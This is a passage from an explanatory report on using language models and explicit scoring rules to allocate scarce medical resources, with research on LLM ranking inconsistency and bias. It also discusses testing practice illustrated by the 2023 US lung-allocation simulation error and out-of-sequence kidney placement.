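1. A language model, Google's Gemini Pro, receives the request and a list of the facts on record, and writes two candidate reward functions as code.
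2. A simulator trains a calling strategy on each candidate.
3. The simulator reports what share of the good outcomes went to each age, education and income group, among others.
4. The language model compares these shares with the request and picks the better candidate, which serves as an example for a second round.

The researchers tested 16 requests in a simulation built from the records of 7,668 mothers. For each request, they also wrote their own reward function to represent its intended meaning. On their scale, calling mothers at random scores 0 and a strategy trained on their own reward scores 1. The standard reward averaged 0.57, the language model's first attempts 0.87, and its choices after comparing outcomes 0.93.

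Some of the code fits the requests less well than this average suggests. For a request to favour older mothers, the researchers' reward gave 2.1 points for a listening mother in the oldest group and 0.1 for any other, a ratio of 21 to 1. In the published example, the language model's first version gave 1.0 and 0.6. Its revised version gave 1.2 and 1.0, which is further from the intended ratio and would have given older mothers only a slight priority, even if a manager had wanted a strong one.

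Another request concerned mothers who were "technically challenged", which the researchers took to mean that they relied on a husband's or family phone. One of the model's attempts also favoured mothers who were illiterate or took calls in the evening. Over repeated runs, only about 6% of the facts used in the revised rewards for this request matched those the researchers had used. Behari and colleagues describe the model's precision as consistently high, which is true of several requests but not of this one. They suggest that the strategy still performed reasonably because the model had found correlated facts. A reward built on such facts could score well while giving a mother priority for a reason the manager never mentioned, although the model's output is code, so people can at least read it and object to that reason.

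### Requests that conflict

A manager who asks for priority for "low-income mothers and older mothers" has not said what to do when the two groups compete for the same calls. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that the earlier system settled such conflicts unpredictably, sometimes strongly favouring one group and sometimes choosing a reward function when another candidate was better for both.

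Verma and colleagues therefore let the language model write 20 candidates but took the final choice away from it. A separate program, the adjudicator, scores every candidate on each part of the request, and the user chooses how to combine the scores. Three invented candidates show why that choice matters:

| Candidate | Gain for low-income mothers | Gain for older mothers | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
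|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 1 | **21** | 20 | 1 |
| Y | 9 | 8 | 17 | 72 | **8** |
| Z | 14 | 6 | 20 | **84** | 6 |

Adding the scores selects X, multiplying them selects Z, and looking at the worse-off group selects Y. A committee can debate these options without reading code and record its decision as it would any other.

The scores don't have to be perfect. If every score is within a factor α of its true value, the adjudicator's choice loses at most 1 − α² of the best achievable result, or 19% when α is 0.9.

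Favouring one group can also take calls away from people whom the request doesn't mention. When the earlier system followed a request to prioritise low-income mothers, highly educated mothers lost out. Verma and colleagues tried to prevent such side effects in two ways, by adding an instruction to the language model's prompt and by adding a score to the adjudicator. These are averages over simulations based on ARMMAN's data:

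| Method | Gain for the groups named in the request (%) | Unintended shift among other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| Language model chooses, with an instruction to avoid shifts | −0.3 | 0.276 |
| Adjudicator chooses | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| Adjudicator chooses, with a score for avoiding shifts | 15.4 | 0.099 |

The extra instruction eliminated the benefit to the intended groups and hardly reduced the side effects, while the extra score cut the side effects by about two-thirds. Both methods used the same language model, so the improvement came from making the trade-off explicit.

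Neither system allocated real calls in these experiments. Because health workers phone so few mothers, Verma and colleagues had to generate the effects of calls artificially. Behari and colleagues tested only English requests, and say that any real use would need field trials, ethical approval and health experts to monitor how the benefits are distributed across groups. Both teams used an early Gemini model, so newer ones may well write better reward functions, but the manager would still have to specify how strongly to favour older mothers.

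### A language model that applies written criteria

A hospital could skip the objective altogether, give a language model its policy and the patients' records, and ask who should come first. Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, tested a simple form of this with American transplant records. They asked three models whether each of five kidneys suited each of five candidates, according to criteria that fit into three lines:

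```
height difference under 12.5 cm
weight difference under 15 kg
compatible blood types
```

Without the criteria, the models gave the right answer 69% to 78% of the time. With the criteria in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 80%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 84% and GPT-4o 88%. Claude never approved an unsuitable match under these instructions, but it rejected half of the suitable ones. Adding four worked examples raised Claude's accuracy to 87% and lowered GPT-4o's to 75%.

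An ordinary program would apply these three criteria correctly every time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better on such a short list. But a hospital policy is much longer, and the test shows that two models given the same instructions can fail in opposite ways, one by missing good matches and the other by approving bad ones.

Murray and colleagues also asked the models to rank 15 suitable candidates for each of 20 kidneys, repeating each question with the candidates in different orders. The rankings varied between runs, and GPT-4o's varied most. One candidate had waited 682 days but had a blood type that can accept a kidney from any donor. The models seem to have given more weight to the long wait in some runs and to the ease of finding a match in others. A composite score would have fixed the relative weight of the two.

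When the researchers asked for a single recipient and left out height, weight and blood type, GPT-4o and Claude chose women disproportionately often and Gemini chose men. Twenty kidneys are too few to measure a bias precisely. But when the relevant facts don't settle the choice, a model has to base it on something else in the record, which the hospital may not want it to use.

### Comparing models' choices with people's

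Studies of moral choices show what a model is likely to do where the policy gives no instruction. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions of pairs of patients that people had judged in earlier experiments, including the 28 pairs from Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey. The models mostly agreed with people when one patient had every advantage. All the models ranked the same two patient types at the top and the same two at the bottom.

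The models differed from people, and from each other, on the cases in between. People generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, and many of the models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patient's health or drinking habits. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. These four models were in effect applying tiered rules that no committee had adopted.

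Average agreement can also hide unstable answers. Suppose a model agrees with the surgical committee on 90 of 100 pairs, and on 90 again after somebody rewords the question. If it disagreed on ten entirely different pairs the second time, the new wording reversed its choice in 20 pairs. A hospital therefore needs to know how many choices change, as well as the two averages.

Dickerson and colleagues measured something close to this on 14 pairs. They didn't paraphrase the descriptions, but they changed how they presented them:

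| Change | Most stable models | Least stable model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each question without the earlier conversation | 0% of choices changed | 36% |
| Put the questions in a different order | 0% | 43% |
| Describe patient B before patient A | 0% | 36% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same choices throughout, so instability isn't inevitable. Nearly all the changes occurred when the patients had different numbers of dependants, so a hospital that tested only age and drinking would have missed them.

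People are inconsistent too, but their disagreement can show that a case is close. Across the 14 pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the answers from the eight models listed. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin, even on pairs that divided people. A manager who saw only the model's answer would not know the case was close.

A newer study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), found almost the opposite. It tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In each case, two patients needed the same kidney, and one had damaged their health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. In the original experiment, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient. Models with reasoning did so only 9.4% of the time, and models without it did so 24.7% of the time. Most of the models nearly always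 chose at random.

The models rated patients as responsible for their behaviour almost exactly as much as people did, with an average of 4.43 out of 5 compared with 4.42. But they rated allocating the kidney on the basis of that behaviour as much more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. A doctor who agreed with a model about responsibility might wrongly expect to agree with it about whether behaviour should affect who gets the kidney.

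To check whether the wording of the random option explained the result, Hosseini and colleagues replaced it with phrases such as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance", but the preference remained. They attribute the contrast with the earlier study to their cases, in which the two patients differed only in the behaviour. The medical setting did affect some models' choices. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku always chose at random for kidneys and lung cancer treatment, but gave a hip replacement to the non-smoker 85% of the time. That might be defensible, because smoking complicates recovery from hip surgery, but a hospital should adopt such a policy on smokers deliberately.

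The right standard for a model is how faithfully it follows the hospital's policy, not whether it agrees with the public. The public in Freedman and colleagues' survey favoured lighter drinkers, while many clinicians and ethicists would refuse to count drinking at all. The models that drew lots were more faithful than the public to a policy that ignores past behaviour, and less faithful to one that counts it. Neither study gave the models a hospital's policy to follow, so the results describe the models' defaults and can't show how well a clear instruction would override them.

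### What hospitals use in 2026

Hosseini and colleagues describe language models as already part of clinical work, where they help with documentation, diagnosis and treatment recommendations. There is much less evidence that hospitals let them rank patients for a scarce resource. Murray and colleagues mention that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, in North Carolina, announced in 2024 that it would work on generative AI for organ allocation, but this doesn't establish that a model has ranked anyone. ARMMAN's scheduler has been used for years, but it allocates phone calls, and its language model versions were simulations.

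It is unclear how many hospitals use learned systems to allocate beds, theatre time or staff, and what objectives those systems have. A vendor's own figures are not enough to tell, since the discharge program on the invented ward would also have shown shorter stays, which a brochure could have presented as a success. Before buying such a system, a hospital should ask what it rewards or predicts, and look for a report by another hospital or an independent researcher on how many patients returned or died, as well as how many beds were freed.

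### Keeping the ranking rule explicit

The surgical committee could let a language model read records and draft proposals while an ordinary program does the ranking. The evidence mostly favours this arrangement. An explicit rule gives the same answer however somebody phrases the question, and a patient who asks why they came fourth can get an explanation that matches the actual calculation. Verma and colleagues got better results by moving the final choice from the language model to a visible formula.

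Training a model on people's decisions isn't clearly better. Dickerson and colleagues trained four models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of new choices before training and 77% after. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that anyone can read, predicted 78%. When the researchers added the option of a coin flip, the trained models began to use it, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice.

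The best argument against an explicit rule is that it uses only the fields somebody thought to include. Stanford's formula apparently had no way to handle a resident without a fixed unit, a problem that a person reading the list might have spotted immediately. A language model can read a referral letter that no formula can use, and it may identify a circumstance that the committee forgot. That doesn't settle how much the circumstance should count, so the model can put the patient on a list for a surgeon to review, and the committee can then decide whether the rule needs another field.

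This division works only if the model supplies facts and the rule alone sets the priorities. A referral letter might include the sentence, "She can no longer climb stairs and looks after her husband, who has dementia."

| Request to the model | Possible output | Who sets the priority |
|---|---|---|
| Does the letter say that she cares for someone? | Yes, with the sentence that says so | The committee, through the rule |
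| Can she climb stairs? | No, with the sentence that says so | The committee, through the rule |
| When did the pain start? | Not stated | The committee, once a clerk has found out |
| How urgent is she, from 0 to 100? | 70 | Mostly the model |

A clerk can check the first three answers against the letter in seconds. If the model misreads the letter, the wrong fact will move a patient up or down the list, but the clerk can see the mistake and correct it. Nothing in the letter can confirm the urgency score of 70. If the hospital feeds that number into a composite score with a 60% weight on urgency, the formula will look explicit even though the language model determines most of the ranking.

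## Testing the system before it decides anything

The surgical committee has a program that ranks patients by an explicit rule, and a surgeon has compared the code with the policy. Nobody knows yet what lists the program will produce in a crowded week when half the records are incomplete. The hospital can find out through a series of tests that starts with an afternoon of testing on invented patients and ends with months of testing on live cases.

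### Cases that the committee ranks by hand

For the first test, an analyst describes about 20 hypothetical weeks, and the committee decides who should have surgery in each. The members should settle their lists before they see the software's, because people easily find reasons to support an answer they have already seen.

In the week with six patients and 300 minutes, some members will probably want to book patient A, who has an urgency of 90. The software books C, D and B, since A scores only 56.7. Either those members overlooked how long C and D have waited, or urgency should have more than 60% of the weight.

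The analyst should compare scores as well as names. If a programmer swapped the two weights by mistake, the software would still book B, C and D that week, but B would score 58 instead of 62.

The SRTR, which ran the simulations for the American lung score, does something similar when it prepares to simulate an organ policy. *SRTR Simulation Study Process Overview* (Pyke, Weaver and Wood, 2024) describes how analysts translate the written policy into a computer-readable file. They then use a small tool to produce single match runs from the file, and go over the work with senior staff to make sure it reflects the policy as intended.

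Hand-ranked cases are the best way to find out whether the committee and the programmer understood a sentence differently. But they can reveal problems only in situations the analyst thought to include, such as a tie, a patient on day 329 or an operation longer than any slot.

### Properties that should always hold

A property test doesn't need anyone to know the right list. The tester writes a general statement about the rule, and a program generates thousands of random weeks and looks for one that breaks it. These are five statements for the theatre score, with the results for the formula as it stands:

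| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Waiting longer never lowers a patient's rank | Holds |
| Of two patients alike in everything else, the one who has waited longer goes first | Fails when both have waited at least 60 weeks |
| The software never scores a patient whose urgency is missing | Fails, because it reads a blank as zero |
| Renumbering the records never changes the list | Fails when two patients tie |
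| Extra theatre time never costs anyone a place | Fails in some weeks |

The first failure in the table comes from the 60-week cap in the formula. A patient who has waited 60 weeks and one who has waited 100 weeks both get the full 40 points for waiting. If their urgency is equal, the record number decides between them. If the 60-week patient has one more point of urgency, that patient goes first. The committee may want a cap so that very long waits don't outweigh urgency, but the analyst may have chosen 60 because nobody on the list had waited longer.

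The missing value does more damage. Suppose a surgeon forgot to enter B's urgency. B keeps the 20 points for waiting and loses the other 42:

| Patient | Score with B's urgency | Score without it | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 69.3 | 69.3 | 120 |
| D | 64.0 | 64.0 | 60 |
| B | 62.0 | 20.0 | 120 |
| A | 56.7 | 56.7 | 240 |
| E | 31.3 | 31.3 | 60 |
| F | 18.7 | 18.7 | 60 |

C and D still go first and leave 120 minutes. A doesn't fit, E takes 60 minutes, B no longer fits, and F takes the rest. The list changes from C, D, B to C, D, E, F, so B, the second most urgent patient, loses a place to E and F, the two least urgent. Nothing on the booking screen would look wrong, and a manager might think the new list is better because it uses every minute and treats four patients instead of three.

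The simplest fix is to produce no list until someone fills in the blank. The SRTR's simulator, for example, will not run if a required field is missing. But a blank can legitimately mean zero, so somebody has to decide for each field whether to treat it that way. About 80% of adult lung candidates have no antibody value on record because their centres have reported no antigens the candidates must avoid, and the SRTR's researchers treat those blanks as zeros.

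The last row of the table may show a mistake in the property rather than in the software. With 420 minutes, the software books C, D, B, E and F. With 540, A fits in after B and takes 240 minutes, so E and F lose their places. Most surgeons would presumably accept that, since A is the sickest patient on the list. If they do, the tester should strike out the property and record why.

Property tests are good for finding strange combinations of inputs, but they are weak evidence that the priorities are right, because the program with the swapped weights would get the same five results.

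### Where proof is feasible

Thousands of random weeks without a failure are strong evidence, but a short, exact rule sometimes allows a proof that no failure exists. For example, the first property holds for the theatre formula because the points for waiting never fall as the wait gets longer, and nothing else in a patient's score depends on the wait. A longer wait therefore can't lower the patient's score, and it leaves everyone else's unchanged, so the patient can't drop in rank.

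By the same reasoning, waiting longer never causes a patient to lose a place on the list. A patient who moves up has fewer people ahead of her, so at least as much theatre time is left when her turn comes.

Computer scientists have done this for a real matching method. The system that assigns American medical graduates to hospital training posts builds on an algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In its simplest form, each applicant applies to a first choice, and each hospital provisionally holds its favourite and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and the process repeats until none of them has anywhere left to apply. The result is stable, meaning that no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got.

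Tobias Nipkow, a computer scientist in Munich, verified a version of the algorithm with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. His proof covers every possible set of preferences, which testing could not do. But it only covers a version with one place per hospital. The real system also lets couples apply together, and then a stable assignment sometimes doesn't exist.

Proof is probably worth the effort for a hospital's hard constraints and for a few properties of the score. It isn't feasible for a phrase as vague as "the sickest first", and it is rarely practical for a large learned model. A proof about the formula also assumes that the data are correct. If a patient's waiting time is counted from the wrong date, the score may be wrong even though the proof is valid.

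### A second program and last year's lists

If a colleague has independently encoded the policy to check how the programmer read it, the hospital can also run both programs on the generated weeks and review every week where their lists differ. This catches mistakes that break no stated property, such as the swapped weights, but not cases where the programmer and the colleague misread the policy in the same way.

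Replaying past cases tests the software on real records. The analyst runs it on the waiting list as it stood each Monday last year, then asks a surgeon to explain the biggest differences between the software's choices and those the booking staff made. A replay usually reveals problems in the data, such as a clinic that never records urgency.

A replay of old records can't show how the queue would have developed under the software. A patient the software would have treated in March is still waiting in the April records if the booking staff passed them over. Old records may also leave out the outcome that matters. One SRTR simulation of kidney and pancreas allocation used only donors whose organs had been transplanted, so it could not show whether a new policy would waste more organs.

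### Simulation

In a simulation, patients arrive, get worse, have their operations or die, and each week's list depends on the weeks before it. The simulation can show what a single list can't, such as how long Patient A might wait. A gains two-thirds of a point for each week of waiting, so whether A waits a month or half a year depends on who joins the list in the meantime.

Serious simulations take a long time to prepare. According to Pyke and colleagues, an SRTR study can take from several weeks to several months. Besides the policy file, the program needs records of donors and candidates, and statistical models that predict, for example, whether a surgeon will accept an offer. Each policy is typically run ten times, with each run simulating at least a year of allocation.

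The weakness of this method is that a simulator is also a large program, with its own assumptions and errors. One instructive failure in organ allocation came from such an error.

### The lung forecast

People with blood type O can generally accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to candidates of any blood type. If a policy doesn't protect type O candidates, other candidates take lungs that type O candidates need. The score that the United States introduced for lungs on 9 March 2023 was supposed to help them by giving points to people who are hard to match. The SRTR's 2021 simulation forecast that the score would raise type O candidates' share of transplants from 45.6% to 51.1%.

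It fell from 46.5% to 39.0% over the first six months, according to Cleveland Clinic's *New Transplant Simulation Model Framework Addresses Limitations of Current Models*.

OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) attributes the wrong forecast to a simulation that let candidates receive lungs from donors with incompatible blood types. The new policy appeared to serve type O patients well because the simulation gave them lungs that would have killed them in reality.

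No real patient received incompatible lungs for this reason. *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, states that the allocation system itself screened blood types correctly. The harm came from the points awarded for blood type. Blood type could contribute up to 5 of the 100 points, but the steep rating scale gave type O candidates only 0.4550, against 0.0455 for type A. A type A candidate therefore needed a lead of just 0.41 points on the other factors to rank ahead of a type O candidate for type O lungs. Under the old rules, candidates with the donor's own blood type had ranked ahead of those with a different but compatible type in the same zone and age group. The new policy had nearly abolished that protection, and the faulty simulator hid the effect.

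The monitoring report that exposed the problem was otherwise positive. At a meeting on 13 July, OPTN (2023) compared three months before the launch with three months after it. Transplants had risen by about 16%, and the number of patients who died or became too sick for a transplant while waiting had fallen from 52 to 30. But transplants to type O recipients had dropped from 308 to 276. Analysts then re-examined the simulation to find out why it had forecast the opposite.

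Minutes of the lung committee's meeting on 3 August, also from OPTN (2023), describe a replay in which candidates with the donor's own blood type were less common in the first 20 places on match runs than under the old rules, but more common further down. Candidates near the top differ by several points on urgency and other attributes, so half a point for blood type makes no difference there. It matters further down, where scores are closer but the chances of a transplant are lower.

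### Why review missed it

The full answer is not public. OPTN told the Chicago Tribune that it keeps its root-cause analyses confidential so that participants will be candid (*Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients*, 2024). The American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained that OPTN's disclosure of the problem was "best characterized as 'hidden in plain sight'". OPTN replied that its monitoring had worked as intended. Confidentiality may well help staff speak frankly, but it also prevents other institutions from learning which check failed.

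The old rules sorted candidates into ordered groups, such as "blood type identical, within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital" (OPTN, 2024). A candidate whose blood type appeared in no group would drop out without any separate check. A composite score has no such groups, so something else has to remove incompatible candidates before the ranking starts. Pyke and colleagues list confusion between screening and the criteria for these groups as a particular pitfall of moving to a composite score. That confusion seems likely to have caused the lung error, though they don't connect their warning to it.

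The policy was meant to help type O candidates, and the simulation forecast that it would. Because people look hardest for errors in results that surprise them, they may also have checked this welcome forecast less carefully.

Ranking a test case by hand could have alerted the committee to the problem. If someone had asked the members to rank a type O and a type A candidate for type O lungs, with the type A candidate half a point ahead on urgency, they would have seen the type A candidate go first. They might then have asked how the rule could help type O candidates.

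### The repair and its measured effect

A full update of the SRTR's simulator would have provided a better test but taken about four weeks, so the committee used a corrected version of an older simulator that was available immediately. That version used older patient data, but the committee also used replays of match runs, which reflect surgeons' more recent decisions about which offers to accept.

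OPTN (2023) records in the minutes for 10 August that analysts had tried weights for blood type from 0 to 20%. Keeping the weight at 5% and changing the rating scale generally did more for type O without raising deaths. Committee leaders cut 11 possible scales to six. Members favoured four of these and asked for one more replay, to see how ill candidates of each blood type were when they received lungs. After two weeks of public comment, the OPTN board approved new points on 22 September, and they took effect five days later:

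| Blood type | Points from 9 March | Points from 27 September | Type O's lead before | Type O's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.4550 | 5.0000 | | |
| B | 0.2439 | 2.2382 | 0.21 | 2.76 |
| A | 0.0455 | 0.3032 | 0.41 | 4.70 |
| AB | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 5.00 |

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared adult candidates in the six and a half months before the change with those in the six and a half months after it. Adjusted for how ill candidates were and for other differences, the transplant rate for type O candidates rose by 29%, from 40% to 52% of the rate for type A candidates before the change. The gap is still large, but the score was not designed to equalise the rates, since urgency and survival carry ten times as much weight as blood type.

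Estimates of the harm vary. OPTN put the shortfall for type O patients at roughly 35 transplants in the first three months. Jesse Schold and colleagues at the University of Colorado calculated 138. Lyden and colleagues estimate that if the repaired points had been in place from the start, type O candidates would have had about 58 more transplants and 4.6 fewer deaths, while candidates with types A and B would have had about 4.8 more deaths. If so, the error shifted deaths from candidates with types A and B to those with type O without adding to the total. Lyden and colleagues are all affiliated with the SRTR, which ran the faulty simulation, and they call this part of their analysis exploratory. None of the estimates includes people who survived the delay but were sicker by the time they got their transplant.

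The repair also had an unintended effect. Tall candidates get lungs faster than short ones, and this gap narrowed after September even though the points for height had not changed. Any change to one attribute in a composite score changes how much the others matter.

### Testing the simulator

The committee had used the simulator to test the new policy, but apparently nobody had checked the simulator itself well enough under that policy. A hospital that relies on a simulator should examine it the same way it would examine the allocation program.

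The usual check is to simulate a past period and compare the results with what happened. Pyke and colleagues describe this as a standard stage in the SRTR's work. The check is necessary, but it can miss an error that appears only under the new rule. If the old groups were keeping incompatible candidates out, a simulation of the old system would have looked right despite the error.

A more direct test is to count events that should be impossible. For example, a table of simulated transplants by donor and recipient blood type would have shown type O adults receiving type A lungs. By May 2024, the SRTR was running a standard report, which covers blood type compatibility, on every new policy file. A second team member also reviews all the code.

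Simulators can check each other if they are independent. The MIT researchers who tried 10,000 sets of weights for the lung committee had used an older version of the SRTR's simulator, so their work couldn't check it. Researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University later built a separate simulator. It puts the fall in type O's share at 8.0 percentage points, close to the real fall of about 7.6. That estimate would have been a valuable warning in 2021, but it is weaker evidence now because the simulator's designers already knew what had happened. Accuracy on one outcome also doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. For patients from 2018 and 2019, the same simulator gave a median travel distance of 202 nautical miles, when the real figure was 165.

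Finally, a tester can plant an error, for example by deleting B's urgency or switching off the check that an operation fits its slot, and see whether the tests catch it. If they don't, they would also miss a real error of that kind.

### Outcomes by group

Both a replay and a simulation should end in a table that shows how each group fares, because totals can hide a loss. Weiss and Weibel (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution*, produced a good model for one after the lung repair. These are some of their figures, each for a period of about three months:

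| | Old rules | Score with original points | Score with new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants to type O recipients | 306 | 320 | 357 |
| Type O transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting | 255 | 216 | 243 |
| Type A transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting | 329 | 422 | 452 |
| Share of type O donors' lungs that went to type O recipients | 86% | 77% | 89% |

The middle column covers July to September, when the original points were still in force. The second row shows that type O candidates were doing worse then than under the old rules. The count in the first row suggests the opposite because it doesn't account for how many more of them were waiting, so a table that gives only counts can mislead. Type O candidates did worse because other people were getting type O lungs, as the last row shows.

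Rates for small groups need careful interpretation because they can swing widely by chance. Type AB recipients, for example, had only 22 to 28 transplants in each period. A table also can't show problems in a group that has no row. Stanford could have made a table by department and still missed its residents, who apparently belonged to no department.

For the theatre, the committee might ask for rows by specialty, age, home district and length of operation. The rows by length would show whether patients like A, who need half a day, ever get a slot.

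### The shadow run

In a shadow run, the software receives live data and produces a list every week, but the bookers still make the real one. The bookers shouldn't see the software's list until theirs is final, or the two lists will start to converge.

A shadow run, in which the software processes current cases but nobody acts on its output, is the first test to use hospital data as it arrives. A replay uses last year's records, which clerks have had months to complete. During a shadow run, the analyst may find that the software reads urgency on Tuesday morning, before surgeons enter it that afternoon.

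A shadow run can miss rare faults. If it covers 400 patients and a fault affects one patient in 1,000, the fault has about a 67% chance of never appearing. A shadow run also can't show how people will respond once the software makes real decisions, because surgeons have no reason to exaggerate a patient's urgency before then.

### The untested change to British liver offering

On 11 September 2019, NHS Blood and Transplant introduced updated schemes for offering kidneys and pancreases. Its review of the liver scheme records that "an unexpected and untested change" also affected how livers were offered from that date. The change altered how many patients appeared by name on liver match runs. NHS Blood and Transplant removed it on 19 September.

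It is unclear whether anyone missed out on a liver during those eight days. Careful tests of the new kidney rules would not have found the fault, because it was in a different scheme that nobody meant to change.

Regression testing guards against this. The hospital keeps a set of old cases with the lists the software produced for them, reruns the cases after every change, and compares the new lists with the saved ones. For liver offering, a few hundred past match runs would probably have been enough, since the number of named patients would have immediately differed from the number in the saved lists.

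The theatre software could fail in the same way. Suppose the outpatient clinic uses the same function to count days waited, and a programmer changes it to subtract pauses, in line with the clinic's policy. A surgical patient who has waited 330 days, including a 30-day pause they asked for, is now counted as having waited 300 and loses the guarantee. The committee decided that pauses don't stop the clock, and the trace from policy to code includes a test with this patient, but nobody will notice the error if the programmer runs only the clinic's tests.

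A regression test detects changes but doesn't show whether the old answer was right. If OPTN had saved its match runs from April 2023 as the standard, the corrected blood type points would have failed the test on many of them. When a change is deliberate, someone who knows the policy has to review the differences and approve the new lists. Reviewers may be tempted to accept them all at once, but unintended changes could then go unnoticed.

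### The release checklist

The hospital should set its limits before the results come in, when nobody yet has a launch date to protect. For the theatre software, the checklist might look like this:

| Who signs | Evidence | What stops the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the surgical committee | The 20 hand-ranked weeks, with a reason for every remaining difference | A difference that nobody can explain |
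| Lead programmer | Property tests and regression tests for every system that shares code with this one | A failed property that the committee hasn't accepted in writing, or any change to a list that nobody meant to change |
| An analyst who didn't write the code | The second program, the planted errors and a count of impossible events in the simulator | A planted error that the tests miss, or a single impossible event |
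| Head of patient records | Eight weeks of shadow running | More than 2% of patients without an urgency score when the software makes the list |
| A patient representative | Simulated outcomes by group | A group whose rate of treatment falls by more than 10%, unless the committee agreed to that beforehand |
| Medical director | All the signatures above, and a rehearsal of going back to booking by hand | A missing signature, or a rehearsal that takes longer than a day |

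Each signature should apply to one exact version of the software. If a programmer corrects even a spelling mistake the night before launch, the automatic tests have to run again.

The medical director also needs a decision about cases already in progress. When OPTN changed the blood type points, some centres had asked for exceptions that would move their patients up. OPTN withdrew the pending requests because they were based on the old points. It left approved exceptions in place and had the system use the higher of the exception and the new score. The surgical committee has to make the same kind of choice for patients whom managers have already promised a date.

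Under this checklist, the lung score would have passed the patient representative's row because the simulated outcomes for type O patients looked excellent. Only the count of impossible events or a committee member puzzled by a hand-ranked case would have stopped it.

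## Keeping the system faithful after launch

A year after the theatre software goes live, its code may be exactly as the committee approved it, yet the hospital may be treating different patients from the ones its priorities call for. Booking staff may have stopped following the list, or surgeons may have learned which answers move a patient up it. The hospital may also have changed, for example by opening a second theatre, so that the weights chosen for last year's queue no longer suit this year's.

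### Kidneys placed out of sequence

Kidney allocation in the United States is the best-documented case of staff abandoning a ranked list. When a kidney becomes available, a procurement organisation, one of the regional non-profits that recover organs from donors, should offer it to candidates in the order of the list, called the match run. Each refusal takes time, and the kidney deteriorates in cold storage. If the organisation fears that nobody will accept in time, it may bypass the list and offer the kidney directly to a hospital it expects to accept. That hospital can choose any of its patients, and the hospitals the organisation skipped may never learn that there was a kidney. HRSA's *Staying Compliant* calls this allocation out of sequence when it departs from the match run in a way that OPTN policy doesn't allow.

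*Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes how Marcus Edsall-Parr, 15, was passed over for a kidney after nearly a decade on the waiting list. He was first in line and the kidney matched him perfectly, but it went to a man 3,557 places below him.

Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, counted 328 kidneys transplanted out of sequence in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of that year's deceased-donor kidney transplants. The median position at which procurement organisations first bypassed someone on the list fell from 466 in 2020 to 29 in 2024, although under a common definition a kidney is hard to place only after the 100th position.

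The usual justification is that these kidneys are poor and would otherwise go to waste. To test it, the researchers looked at 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in order and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from the same person should be about equally good, so any difference between the recipients probably comes from the way the kidneys were placed:

| | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of sequence |
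|---|---|---|
| Recipient's median position on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Privately insured | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Median hours in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |

Bypassing therefore favoured people who were better insured and had spent less time on dialysis, at the expense of those who had waited longer. Only 14% of the second kidneys went to the hospital that had just accepted the first, which is odd if the aim was to find a willing hospital quickly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital may not want to take the same risk twice. They found no significant difference in how long the recipients or their kidneys survived. The registry doesn't record damage to a single kidney, so some of the second kidneys may have been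 worse than the first.

### Does bypassing save organs?

About one in five donated organs goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time, according to KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine shows the US organ transplant* (2026). The government grades procurement organisations partly on how many of their organs are transplanted, although surgeons decide whether to accept them, so it is natural for the organisations to offer a kidney to a few eager hospitals. In an interview published as *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (2026), Yu's co-author Joel Adler says there is "very little debate" that the system needs some kind of rescue route.

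OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* answers that the share of organs going unused rose as bypassing rose. An increase in older and sicker donors could have caused both, which weakens this evidence. In 2025 bypassing declined, and the kidney discard rate fell by 7.2%, according to the Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), an advocacy group that draws no connection between the two. One year can't settle whether bypassing prevents discards, but widespread bypassing was evidently not needed to keep them from rising that year. The paired study can't settle it either, because it includes only transplanted kidneys, but it does show that many bypasses began long before there had been a reasonable attempt to place the kidney through the list.

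Hospitals also skip their own patients. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates With Lower Waiting List Priority* (King, Husain and colleagues, 2023) found that 68% of kidneys at 11 geographically isolated centres went to someone other than the highest-ranked candidate. Some of these decisions may be medically sound. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* hypothesizes that surgeons skip patients who would benefit from waiting for a better kidney. A monitor who counted every skipped patient as a violation would penalize that judgment too.

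### The regulator's response

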